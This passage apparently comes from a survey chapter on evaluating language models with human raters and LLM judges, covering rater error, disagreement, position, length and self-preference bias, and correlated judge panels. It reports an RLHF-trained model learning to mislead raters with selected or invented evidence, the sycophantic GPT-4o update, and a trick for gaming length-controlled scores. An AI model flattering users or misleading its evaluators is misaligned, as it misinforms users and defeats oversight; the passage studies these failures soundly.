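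A flaw on one criterion can also lower a response's ratings on another. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that a model had written for a different prompt. They correctly marked these responses as less relevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though answering a different prompt doesn't make a statement false.

Training a model on human approval can make its mistakes harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people are predicted to like. A small model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its answer. Thirty-five raters had three minutes per question to decide which option was right.

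Training barely changed how often the model was right, but it made its wrong answers more convincing. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. When the reward came from Chatbot Arena votes instead, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Raters earned twice as much for a correct verdict, so they had a reason to be careful. Their feedback suggested that the trained model had learned to pick out favourable evidence or make it up. The model, Llama 2 7B, is now very old. Raters had three minutes, which is short for a long passage, but many evaluations also give raters little time.

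Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found similar weaknesses with answers that involved no special training or tone. They took pairs of long factual answers by GPT-4o mini and planted errors in one answer of each pair. Three non-expert raters called 18% of the pairs ties and chose the correct answer in 77% of the rest, so they identified the better answer in about 63% of all pairs. GPT-4o as a judge also scored 63% with a simple prompt, but 78% with a more detailed prompt and no search, and 81% when it could check facts by web search.

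Raters can also benefit from a language model's help. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people working with language models matched a set of verified labels better than people working without them, particularly on objective questions. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) instructed a language model to list too many possible errors in summaries rather than too few, then had people review the list. The review found errors in 128 of the 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled as consistent with their sources.

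Raters may accept wrong suggestions. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with a language model that argued for an answer chosen in advance. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the always-right model persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. Flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion. Raters seldom learn whether their verdicts were right, so they are closer to the participants without feedback. Giving raters some items with known answers and telling them how they did might help.

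*JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in model responses, uses a stricter safeguard. Two native speakers and two judges mark possible errors separately. An error marked by one speaker is included only if the other agrees, and an error marked by a judge is included only if both speakers agree. Judges can point out errors that the speakers missed, but can't outvote the speakers. The drawback is that the benchmark leaves out any error that only one speaker recognises.

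When a check shows that a rater erred, the evaluator should correct the label but keep the original. The original labels show how often raters make this kind of mistake, and unreviewed responses probably contain more of them. If one rater made most of the mistakes, the evaluator should check that rater's other labels too.

### Unclear criteria

People interpret words such as "helpful" differently, even when they want the same things. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends replacing them with narrower questions, such as whether a response is accurate or complete, and adding examples. It also recommends an "unsure" option. Without one, a rater who can't tell whether "quieter evenings" meets the criterion has to guess, and the guess looks like an opinion. If many raters answer "unsure" for a criterion, it probably needs rewriting.

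*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* clarified a vague set of labelling instructions and found that agreement rose both among people and between people and language models. This required people to label the texts again. Han and Kim tested a less laborious approach, in which a panel of judges finds the unclear criteria and a language model rewrites them.

Their procedure used no human labels. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into separate clauses. Five judges from three companies then applied every clause to a sample of responses, and the clauses were ranked by how often two judges gave different verdicts. The editor rewrote the most contested clauses, up to half the clauses in each part of the rubric and never more than five, after seeing the responses the judges had disagreed on and the judges' reasons. Where possible, the procedure added example responses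 on which all five judges had agreed. As a control, the editor rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way.

Han and Kim set their hypotheses in advance and compared the judges' scores with existing human labels on three datasets. They measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement with people with a measure that varied by dataset.

| Dataset | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
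|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | +0.069 | −0.007 (Kendall's tau) |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | −0.012 | −0.023 (macro F1) |
| USR (dialogue) | +0.027 | +0.005 (rank correlation) |

Alpha on SummEval rose from 0.577 to 0.646, a gain of 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). This was the only result that met the study's criteria for an effect. Alpha was also 0.074 higher than with the control edits, so choosing the contested clauses made a difference.

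The study did not detect any improvement in the judges' agreement with the three experts who had rated the summaries. The interval for the change in tau runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small gain is possible but a large one is unlikely. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after editing the contested clauses than after editing the control clauses (by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012), though each difference could be due to chance.

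This probably happened because the editor had to choose one reading of each contested clause and had no information about which reading the experts held. Suppose it settled the neighbour example by writing "evenings do not count as night". All five judges might then reject the note from Flat 3, and their unanimous verdict would be wrong if most raters think that evenings do count.

The editor changed only five of HealthBench's 34 criteria, which affected 15% of the responses tested, so the study had little chance of finding an effect there. The editor and three of the five judges are Claude models, so they may interpret a clause the same way. Because the human labels predate the edits, the study measures only whether the new wording moved judges towards the experts' original reading, and can't show whether clearer wording would have helped the experts agree with one another.

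Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to find unclear clauses, and using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what they should mean. For the neighbour's note, the evaluator could ask what the user would want. Someone who can't sleep probably cares more about midnight than seven in the evening. Once the wording is settled, raters and judge should both rescore every response that the criterion affects, because rescoring only the seven disputed ones would leave the other 193 scored under the old wording.

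### Differences of opinion

Complete agreement among raters is often rare. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five raters labelled each conversation turn and were unanimous on about a quarter of the turns. In the software datasets that He and colleagues studied, six raters scored how well commit messages described and explained a change. They gave identical scores to only 8.5% of messages for description and 21% for explanation. Larger panels are unanimous less often, so these figures aren't directly comparable.

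An evaluator can deal with a split by taking the majority verdict, asking an expert to decide, or reporting how the labels were spread.

A majority vote gives one label per response, which makes it easy to calculate a judge's sensitivity and specificity. It also removes isolated rater errors, but it can exaggerate differences between models. Suppose 60% of users would accept each of model A's responses, while all users would accept 60% of model B's responses and reject the rest. A randomly chosen user is equally likely to accept a response from either model, but with a large panel, majority voting gives A a score of 100% and B a score of 60%.

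Expert adjudication works well when the question has an answer that expertise helps to find, such as whether medical advice is safe. It is a poor way to settle disagreements about taste. An expert who dislikes jokes would turn a 3–2 split over the neighbour's note into a rejection, and the final data would not show that anyone had disagreed. Adjudication is also expensive, because the hardest cases go to the highest-paid people.

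Reporting the spread keeps this information, so a reader can see that 60% of raters accepted the joke and can apply a stricter or looser rule than the evaluator did. But it requires several labels per response, and raters' mistakes look the same as real differences of opinion. If five raters are each right 80% of the time about a question with a definite answer, at least one will disagree with the others on about 67% of responses. Evaluators should therefore sort out errors and unclear criteria before reporting the spread, or readers will mistake careless labels for differences of opinion.

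The choice between settling on one label and keeping them all can vary from question to question. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, had three law-trained annotators label 220 US Supreme Court opinions. When the annotators disagreed about whether an opinion answered the case's central question with yes or no, a law professor decided. On fourteen questions of interpretation, such as whether the judge relied more on a law's text or its purpose, the researchers kept all three labels. Pairs of annotators agreed 69% of the time on these questions. A similar policy would suit the neighbour's note, with one checked answer on whether it asks for quiet at night and every rater's label kept on whether it is charming.

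In the invented example, raters had real differences of opinion about five disputed responses. Once the rater errors are corrected, the human score could range from 57.5% to 60%, depending on how the evaluator settles those five. The range would be wider if raters also split on some responses where their majority agreed with the judge.

### Predicting a split

There would be less need to collect several labels per response if model judges could predict how people's ratings will split. Recent studies suggest that models can often identify contentious items but are poor at predicting the split.

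Zheng and colleagues let ten models answer "unknown/hard to say". All ten chose this answer more often when the three annotators had split 2–1 than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three had given different answers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 13 models disagreed with one another most on texts that also divided the human coders. Evaluators could therefore use disagreement among several models as a cheap way to find items on which people may disagree too.

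In a harder test, Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict how people's labels were divided. For each of 3,113 pairs of sentences, 100 people had labelled the relationship as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The error is the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual shares, from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for a completely wrong one. Two random halves of the 100 people differed by 0.158 on this measure. The model's error was about three times as large, equivalent to putting roughly 24 of every 100 people under the wrong label. Its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100 and did not predict its error.

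*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) finds a similar gap on emotions. More reasoning may not close it. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 set-ups on three tasks. Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers got worse at representing disagreement, perhaps because such training rewards finding a single right answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped models trained with human feedback. For now, evaluators who want to report a spread of opinion must collect it from people.

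### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI had plenty of evidence before the launch but trusted the wrong part of it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what the company knew.

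OpenAI's offline evaluations, fixed tests of abilities such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version while the company tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Expert testers, who talk to each model before launch in what the company calls "vibe checks", were less happy. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the missing test as a sign that the release was premature.

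OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update because users had responded well, and now says this was the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

The favourable user ratings were weaker evidence than they seemed. The update's training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test measured success partly by the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would probably do well on that test. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI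 said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

In the terms used above, the main fault was in the criterion. Users indicated whether they liked a response at the time, while the testers considered whether the model behaved as it should, so their verdicts could differ even if both groups were careful. The company could have asked the testers for the responses that felt wrong, looked for what those had in common, and had new raters score a larger sample for flattery. This would probably have taken days, but it would have let the company measure what had been a vague impression.

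Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including those involving personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and list known limitations when it announces updates.

OpenAI made these promises a week after the failure, in its own account of what happened. The company doesn't report how many testers had doubts, or how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. The episode is therefore a good reason to investigate such doubts before launch, but weak evidence that expert testers should always overrule users.

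## Correcting for length, answer order and other systematic judge errors

Collecting more verdicts from the same judge won't remove a systematic bias, so evaluators test for known biases one at a time, then change the judge's input or adjust its scores. Many of these tests need no human labels, which makes them cheap but limits which biases they can detect.

### Answer order

The order in which a judge reads two responses can decide its verdict. An evaluator can test for this by having the judge compare each pair in both orders. If the judge prefers a different response after the swap, at least one of its verdicts is wrong.

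Suppose models A and B both answer 100 prompts, and a judge compares their responses in both orders:

| Verdicts | Pairs | A's score per pair |
|---|---|---|
| A wins in both orders | 40 | 1 |
| B wins in both orders | 25 | 0 |
| The first response wins both times | 28 | 0.5 |
| The second response wins both times | 7 | 0.5 |

Model A would win 68 of 100 comparisons if its answer always came first, and 47 if it always came second. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) gives each model half a win when the two verdicts conflict. A wins 40 comparisons in both orders and the verdicts conflict in 35, so A scores 40 + 35 × 0.5, or 57.5%.

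Picking one order at random for each pair would also give A 57.5% on average. If prompts are plentiful, this gives a more precise estimate from the same number of judgements. The margin of error is 6.9 points for 200 prompts judged once each, compared with 7.8 points for 100 prompts judged in both orders. But single verdicts don't show how often the judge's choice changes with the order, so it is worth judging at least some pairs both ways.

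LLM judges often contradict themselves when the order of two answers is swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this on 1,120 pairs of answers and found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

When a judge changes its verdict after the answers are swapped, the cause is sometimes random noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran identical comparisons at the setting meant to make output repeatable, and both of its judges still changed some verdicts. The same model won overall in either order, so position bias could not explain the changes. Evaluators should therefore rerun some pairs without swapping them to see how many verdicts change.

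Awuni and colleagues point out that noise has a ceiling. If a judge picks the response it prefers with probability $p$ each time, whatever the order, the chance that it contradicts itself is

$$2p(1-p) \le 0.5$$

Their four judges, all open models from 2024, contradicted themselves on 55.4% of pairs, and Gemma 2 did so on 78.8%. Both rates are too high for noise alone. When the rate is below 50%, the direction of the contradictions is more informative. Noise would make the judge choose the response shown first both times about as often as the one shown second both times. A split as uneven as the 28 to 7 in the example would occur by chance in about one in 2,000 evaluations.

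The direction of order bias differs from judge to judge. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs of summaries. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these pairs and whichever came first in only one. Order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict on only 142 pairs, and its preference for the second summary was much weaker.

Position bias can also depend on where the prompt places the source text. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 news articles. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first-listed summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second-listed on 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured whichever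 summary was next to the article. Evaluators should therefore remeasure a judge's position bias after rearranging the prompt.

Zarei and colleagues also tried to make the verdicts more consistent. Letting the judge answer "equal" made contradictions more common in six of the eight combinations, partly because judges called a pair equal in one order but not in the other. In the best method, the judge analysed the summaries in writing on each criterion, then compared them with "equal" as an option. This reduced contradictions by 44% to 65% relative to judging each criterion without the written analysis or the "equal" option.

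That baseline overstates the method's benefit, because judging by criterion had made most judges less consistent. Compared with a plain forced choice between the summaries, the rate of contradictions fell in seven combinations but rose from 28% to 36% in the eighth. The judges also became much less decisive, choosing the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. Averaging scores from both orders is simpler and removes a constant position bias from the overall score, even when the judge remains inconsistent.

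Evaluators who can't afford to run the judge on every pair in both orders may be able to predict which pairs need the second call. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four judges. Using only one order, the classifiers predicted which verdicts would change after a swap better than predictors without the activations did. This method only works for judges whose activations the evaluator can read.

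Even when a judge scores responses one at a time, the order of the criteria in a rubric can affect the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering the criteria changed the top-ranked response for 21% to 38% of prompts even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge tested. Shuffling the criteria for each response spreads the effect across models.

### Length

Zarei and colleagues found that judges chose the longer of two summaries in 74% of the comparisons they decided, although the winner was only 13 to 14 words longer on average. The longer summary may have contained more of the article, so this result does not prove bias. A cleaner test is to pad a response with words that add nothing. For example, an evaluator could add "I am writing this note because I wanted to get in touch" to the neighbour's note and have the judge compare the two versions in both orders. A judge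 that consistently chooses the padded note is rewarding length itself.

One way to correct for length is to make the responses equally long before judging them. Asking for a word count isn't enough. When Zarei and colleagues did this, only 7% to 60% of first drafts, depending on the model, were within 10% of the target. So they had a program count the words and send each draft back to the model with the size of the error until the length was close enough. This worked for all but 4 of 800 summaries. The lengths of the compared summaries then differed by about one word on average, and the longer one won 57% of decided comparisons.

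This remedy suits summaries, which often have a length limit anyway. It is less suitable for ordinary chat, where choosing a suitable length is part of the task. Repeated rewriting can also change a response's content. The alternative is to leave the responses unchanged and adjust the scores.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 805 instructions. For each one, a judge compares the tested model's response with that of a fixed baseline model and gives the probability that the tested model's is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) set out to correct the version that used GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline.

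AlpacaEval initially did not control for length because people in its data also preferred longer answers. But once it became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit this. The baseline model's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed.

Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would be if the tested model's responses were as long as the baseline's. To answer this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the predicted probability that $m$ wins is

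$$\text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{\text{sd}(\Delta)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

where $\text{logistic}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The three terms are:

- **Model:** $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is how much better the tested model is overall, in the judge's view.
- **Length:** $\Delta$ is the length of the model's response minus the length of the baseline's. Dividing by its standard deviation puts it on a common scale, and the tanh function flattens out so that each further increase in length matters less. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the effect.
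- **Instruction:** $\gamma_x$ is how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ is how strongly that affects the tested model's chances.

Dubois and colleagues first estimated the difficulty of each instruction from all the models together. They then held these estimates fixed and fitted the other coefficients for each model separately, so that adding a new model would not change the existing scores.

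To get the length-controlled win rate, they set $\Delta$ to zero. Since tanh(0) is 0, the length term disappears, and the score is the average of the remaining predictions:

$$100 \times \text{average over } x \text{ of } \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Suppose the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 0.9 and the instruction term is zero. If a response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, its length term is 0.9 × tanh(1), or 0.69, and its predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.29), or 57%. Removing the length term lowers that chance to logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model was predicted to win more often than not only because its response was longer.

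After the correction, the baseline's win rate varied from 41.9% with concise answers to 51.6% with detailed ones. The win rate of a June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and the model gained 20 places. The Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Because this increase is small, covers few models and had a p-value of 0.07 in a bootstrap test, the evidence that the correction improves rankings is weaker than the evidence that it reduces sensitivity to length.

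The correction could also create a loophole. A developer could cut a model's bad answers down to a few characters, so that the regression attributed their losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that less drastic changes could also raise the controlled score. One model's score ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for.

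AlpacaEval's judge and baseline are now several generations old, and its 2024 rankings are only of historical interest. But public leaderboards still use the same kind of regression, mostly to adjust human votes.

### Style control on Arena

LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced style control in August 2024. The method, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, adds four style features to the Bradley–Terry regression that turns votes into model strengths. These are length in tokens (words or parts of words), and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. For length, the feature is based on

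$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

The length feature is the difference between the two responses' token counts divided by their sum, so an extra 20 tokens gives 0.02 when the responses have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. The regression estimates how much each feature sways voters in general, and the models' strengths then show how each model would perform against opponents with the same style.

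Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. With style control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

Adjusted scores mean something different when they come from people. An automatic judge's preference for long answers is an error if users don't share it, but a person's vote for a long, well-formatted answer records what that person preferred. Arena's ordinary ranking therefore shows which models visitors like, which may matter more to someone choosing a chatbot. Its style-controlled ranking estimates which models they would like if all the models wrote in a similar style, which may matter more to someone who plans to rewrite the answers in a house style.

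Arena still maintained a style-controlled text ranking in 2026. After andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that a model was missing, a member of Arena's staff updated the public dataset by hand. Style control doesn't suit every task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard returned to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores in August 2025 because style affected votes differently in search.

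In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct for two other biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. People favoured the response on the left, and also models from the same company as the one they had already been talking to. Arena gave each bias its own term in the regression. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.

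### When extra length is useful

Longer answers are sometimes better, which complicates length control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this with the example of a reasoning question, where explaining each step makes an answer both longer and better. A regression that uses only length and verdicts may attribute the benefit of the explanation to length, and so penalise a model for being thorough.

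The regression AlpacaEval uses to correct for length doesn't attribute all of a long-winded model's success to length. It has a separate term for the model, which captures any advantage that is the same on every prompt. It estimates the length coefficient from whether the model wins more often on the prompts where it writes more. The correction therefore preserves credit for general quality, but it can remove credit for an individual answer that is longer because the prompt called for more detail.

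The rise in correlation with Arena also suggests that length control was not mostly removing real quality. Arena's ranking at the time included people's own preference for longer answers, so if length control had mostly removed real quality, the two rankings should have moved apart. Instead they moved slightly closer, which suggests that the judge valued length more than people did. With a p-value of 0.07, this evidence is suggestive at best.

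Randomised experiments would give stronger evidence, and Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang said in 2024 that they hoped to run some. Until then, an evaluator should report scores with and without length control. If length control reverses the ranking of two models, people can read a sample of the prompts on which the longer answer won and decide whether the extra text was useful. If the user has set a length limit, as in the neighbour's note, code should enforce it, and neither score needs adjusting for it.

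### Preference for related models

Awuni and colleagues show that comparing the wins a judge gives its own family of models with those it gives others is a poor test of self-preference, because the models differ in quality. By this measure, their Qwen 2.5 judge favoured Qwen's answers by 16 percentage points, while their Yi 1.5 judge showed no bias. But Qwen was the strongest model and Yi the weakest, so a fair judge would also have given Qwen the most wins.

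A better test of whether judges favour their own model family keeps the answers the same and changes the judge. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons when Qwen was the judge and an average of 54.4% with the other three judges. Yi's answers won 49.7% when Yi was the judge and an average of 42.1% with the other three. Both judges favoured their own family by 7.6 points. Across the four families, this preference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama 3.1 to 8.4 for Gemma 2, and it persisted when the analysis accounted for human verdicts on the same answers.

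Familiarity may partly explain the preference. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to it, with each token about twice as probable on average. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for predictability, the estimated family effect fell by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because good writing might also be more predictable to a judge.

Other recent studies found smaller effects or none. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same kind of comparison and found that Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family. In Zarei and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS-120B showed no overall preference for its own summaries relative to the other judges.

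The supposed source of a text may affect a judge's score more than the text itself. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written answers, so that writing style and quality could not affect the result. Self-preference disappeared when the source of the selection was hidden from the judges. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

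The easiest remedy is to remove model names from everything the judge sees, including any place where a response names its maker. It is also sensible to use a judge from a family that isn't competing. Where that is impossible, the evaluator can use judges from several families and report how the result changes when each one is left out. These steps are worth taking for close contests because the average preference in Awuni and colleagues' data, 6.7 points, was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten.

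Judging each pair in both orders can hide family preference, because contradictory verdicts count as a tie and any preference on that pair disappears from the score. The preference averaged 21.1 points on the pairs that judges decided consistently, but those pairs are not a representative sample, so this figure is not a corrected estimate. Still, a small measured preference is weak evidence that a very inconsistent judge has little family bias.

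### Leniency without a reference answer

A lenient judge passes responses that people would reject. Leniency is a particular risk when the judge has no reference answer, because a fluent mistake can look like a good answer. The evaluator can test for it by including responses that are certainly bad, such as a polite note about the weather in place of the note to the neighbour, and counting how many pass. To measure leniency on realistic responses, the evaluator has to compare the judge's verdicts with human labels.

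In Wen and colleagues' 2026 test of constraint checking, described earlier, even the best judge's F1 was 0.23 lower for broken constraints than for met ones. F1 also falls when a judge wrongly fails good responses, so the gap doesn't measure leniency alone. Lee, Koh and colleagues found clearer evidence of leniency, as judges often passed constraints that were only partly met.

A judge's leniency helps weak models most, because they produce more bad responses that it can wrongly accept. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, a model whose responses people accept 90% of the time would score 84% on average, 6 points too low. A model whose responses people accept 40% of the time would score 54%, 14 points too high.

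Giving the judge a reference answer often helps, although Lyu and colleagues found that it made a judge worse at assessing brainstorming. The evaluator can also ask the judge to list faults before giving a verdict. Either change may make a lenient judge too harsh, so the evaluator should check both sensitivity and specificity afterwards. Switching to pairwise comparisons avoids the problem only because the judge no longer decides whether a response is acceptable.

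### Adding more judges

If judges have different faults, a majority vote among several should be more accurate than a single judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets about how sentences relate. Each item also had labels from 100 people, and a judge counted as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of them. The models also judged 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response in each pair is known to be better.

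Kohli recorded a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct verdict, and calculated how strongly the errors of every two judges correlated. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $r$, they are worth

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

independent votes. This is the formula given earlier for several raters labelling the same prompt. On RewardBench the average correlation was 0.44, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99 votes. On the first sentence dataset it was 0.391, which gives 2.18.

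Adding more judges would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.44 a panel of any size has at most 1/0.44, or about 2.3, effective votes. In the first dataset, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

| Dataset | Nine-judge majority | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
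| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (choice of explanation) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (response pairs) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Comparing a panel with the best single judge is somewhat unfair to the panel, because finding the best judge takes human labels. On MNLI the nine judges averaged only 67.5%, so the panel scored 4.5 points higher than a judge picked at random would on average. An evaluator with no labels might reasonably use a panel, but one with a few hundred would probably do better to find and use the best judge.

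Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors independent. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a statistical model of their errors, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through correlation.

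Some shared errors on the sentence datasets may come from items on which people were divided, but the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. None of the tasks involved scoring open-ended responses on a scale, so judges' errors could be more or less correlated when they do that.

### Why judges agree with one another

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, examined open-ended answers directly. In the June 2026 study's main comparison, five judges and three human raters scored 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. These were the average correlations between two judges, two people, and a judge and a person:

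| What they scored | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Made-up content | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two rows, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people, so the judges' scores alone would not have revealed the problem. Most of this gap disappeared on the checkable requirements.

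The geometry is a way of picturing these correlations. If a judge's scores for all the answers form a list of numbers, the list can be drawn as an arrow in a space with one dimension per answer. After subtracting each list's average, the angle $\theta$ between two arrows satisfies

$$\cos\theta = |r|$$

where $r$ is the correlation. Perfect correlation means an angle of 0°, and no correlation means 90°.

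Averaging several judges' scores cancels the differences between them and keeps what they share. If what they share matched the human scores, a larger panel would keep getting closer to them. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by holding out one of three human raters and comparing both that rater and the judges with the average of the other two. They treated each set of scores as a vector and measured its angle from that average, so a smaller angle means closer agreement. For quality of language, the angle was 64.4° for the held-out rater, 75.4° on average for a single judge and 67.6° for a panel of five. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges gave 66.5°, still slightly worse than one more person. For the checkable requirements, two judges were enough to beat the held-out rater.

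Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that the judges share a direction because their training data overlap and they were trained to be helpful in similar ways. The analysis uses only the scores, so it can't confirm this. It also can't show whether the judges fail to notice what people care about or notice it but give it little weight. Model family doesn't explain the shared direction, since the closest pairs of judges came from different companies and judges didn't favour models from their own family. In a test on a separate set of medical questions, training judges on human ratings made them use more of the scale but barely changed the angle.

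The gap ranged from large in Bengali to almost nothing in Telugu, so it may be different in English. Still, the result fits Han and Kim's experiment, in which judges given rewritten rubrics agreed more with one another but no more with experts.

### Errors that only human labels reveal

Most of these tests change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order, some padding or a model's name, and check whether the verdict changes. They can't detect an error that the change doesn't affect. For example, a judge that always chose the ruder of two notes to the neighbour would pass the order test. Removing a bias also doesn't guarantee better agreement with people. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, balancing the order of the criteria did not necessarily improve the correlation with human ratings.

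Automatic tests without human judgements only partly reveal a judge's biases towards length and its own model family. Padding responses with filler can show that a judge rewards empty words, but not how much detail users want. Comparing judges can show that one model favours responses from its own family more than other models do, but would miss a preference that all the models share. Lyu and colleagues detected one such preference, a strong bias towards model responses over human-written ones, only because their benchmark included both.

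Measuring judges' leniency on realistic responses and their shared blind spots requires human labels. It is best to settle the prompt, the answer order and any length control before using those labels to measure the judge's errors, because changing any of these settings can alter its sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator can then correct the score statistically for the remaining errors.

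## Estimating a model's score from few human labels and many automatic ones

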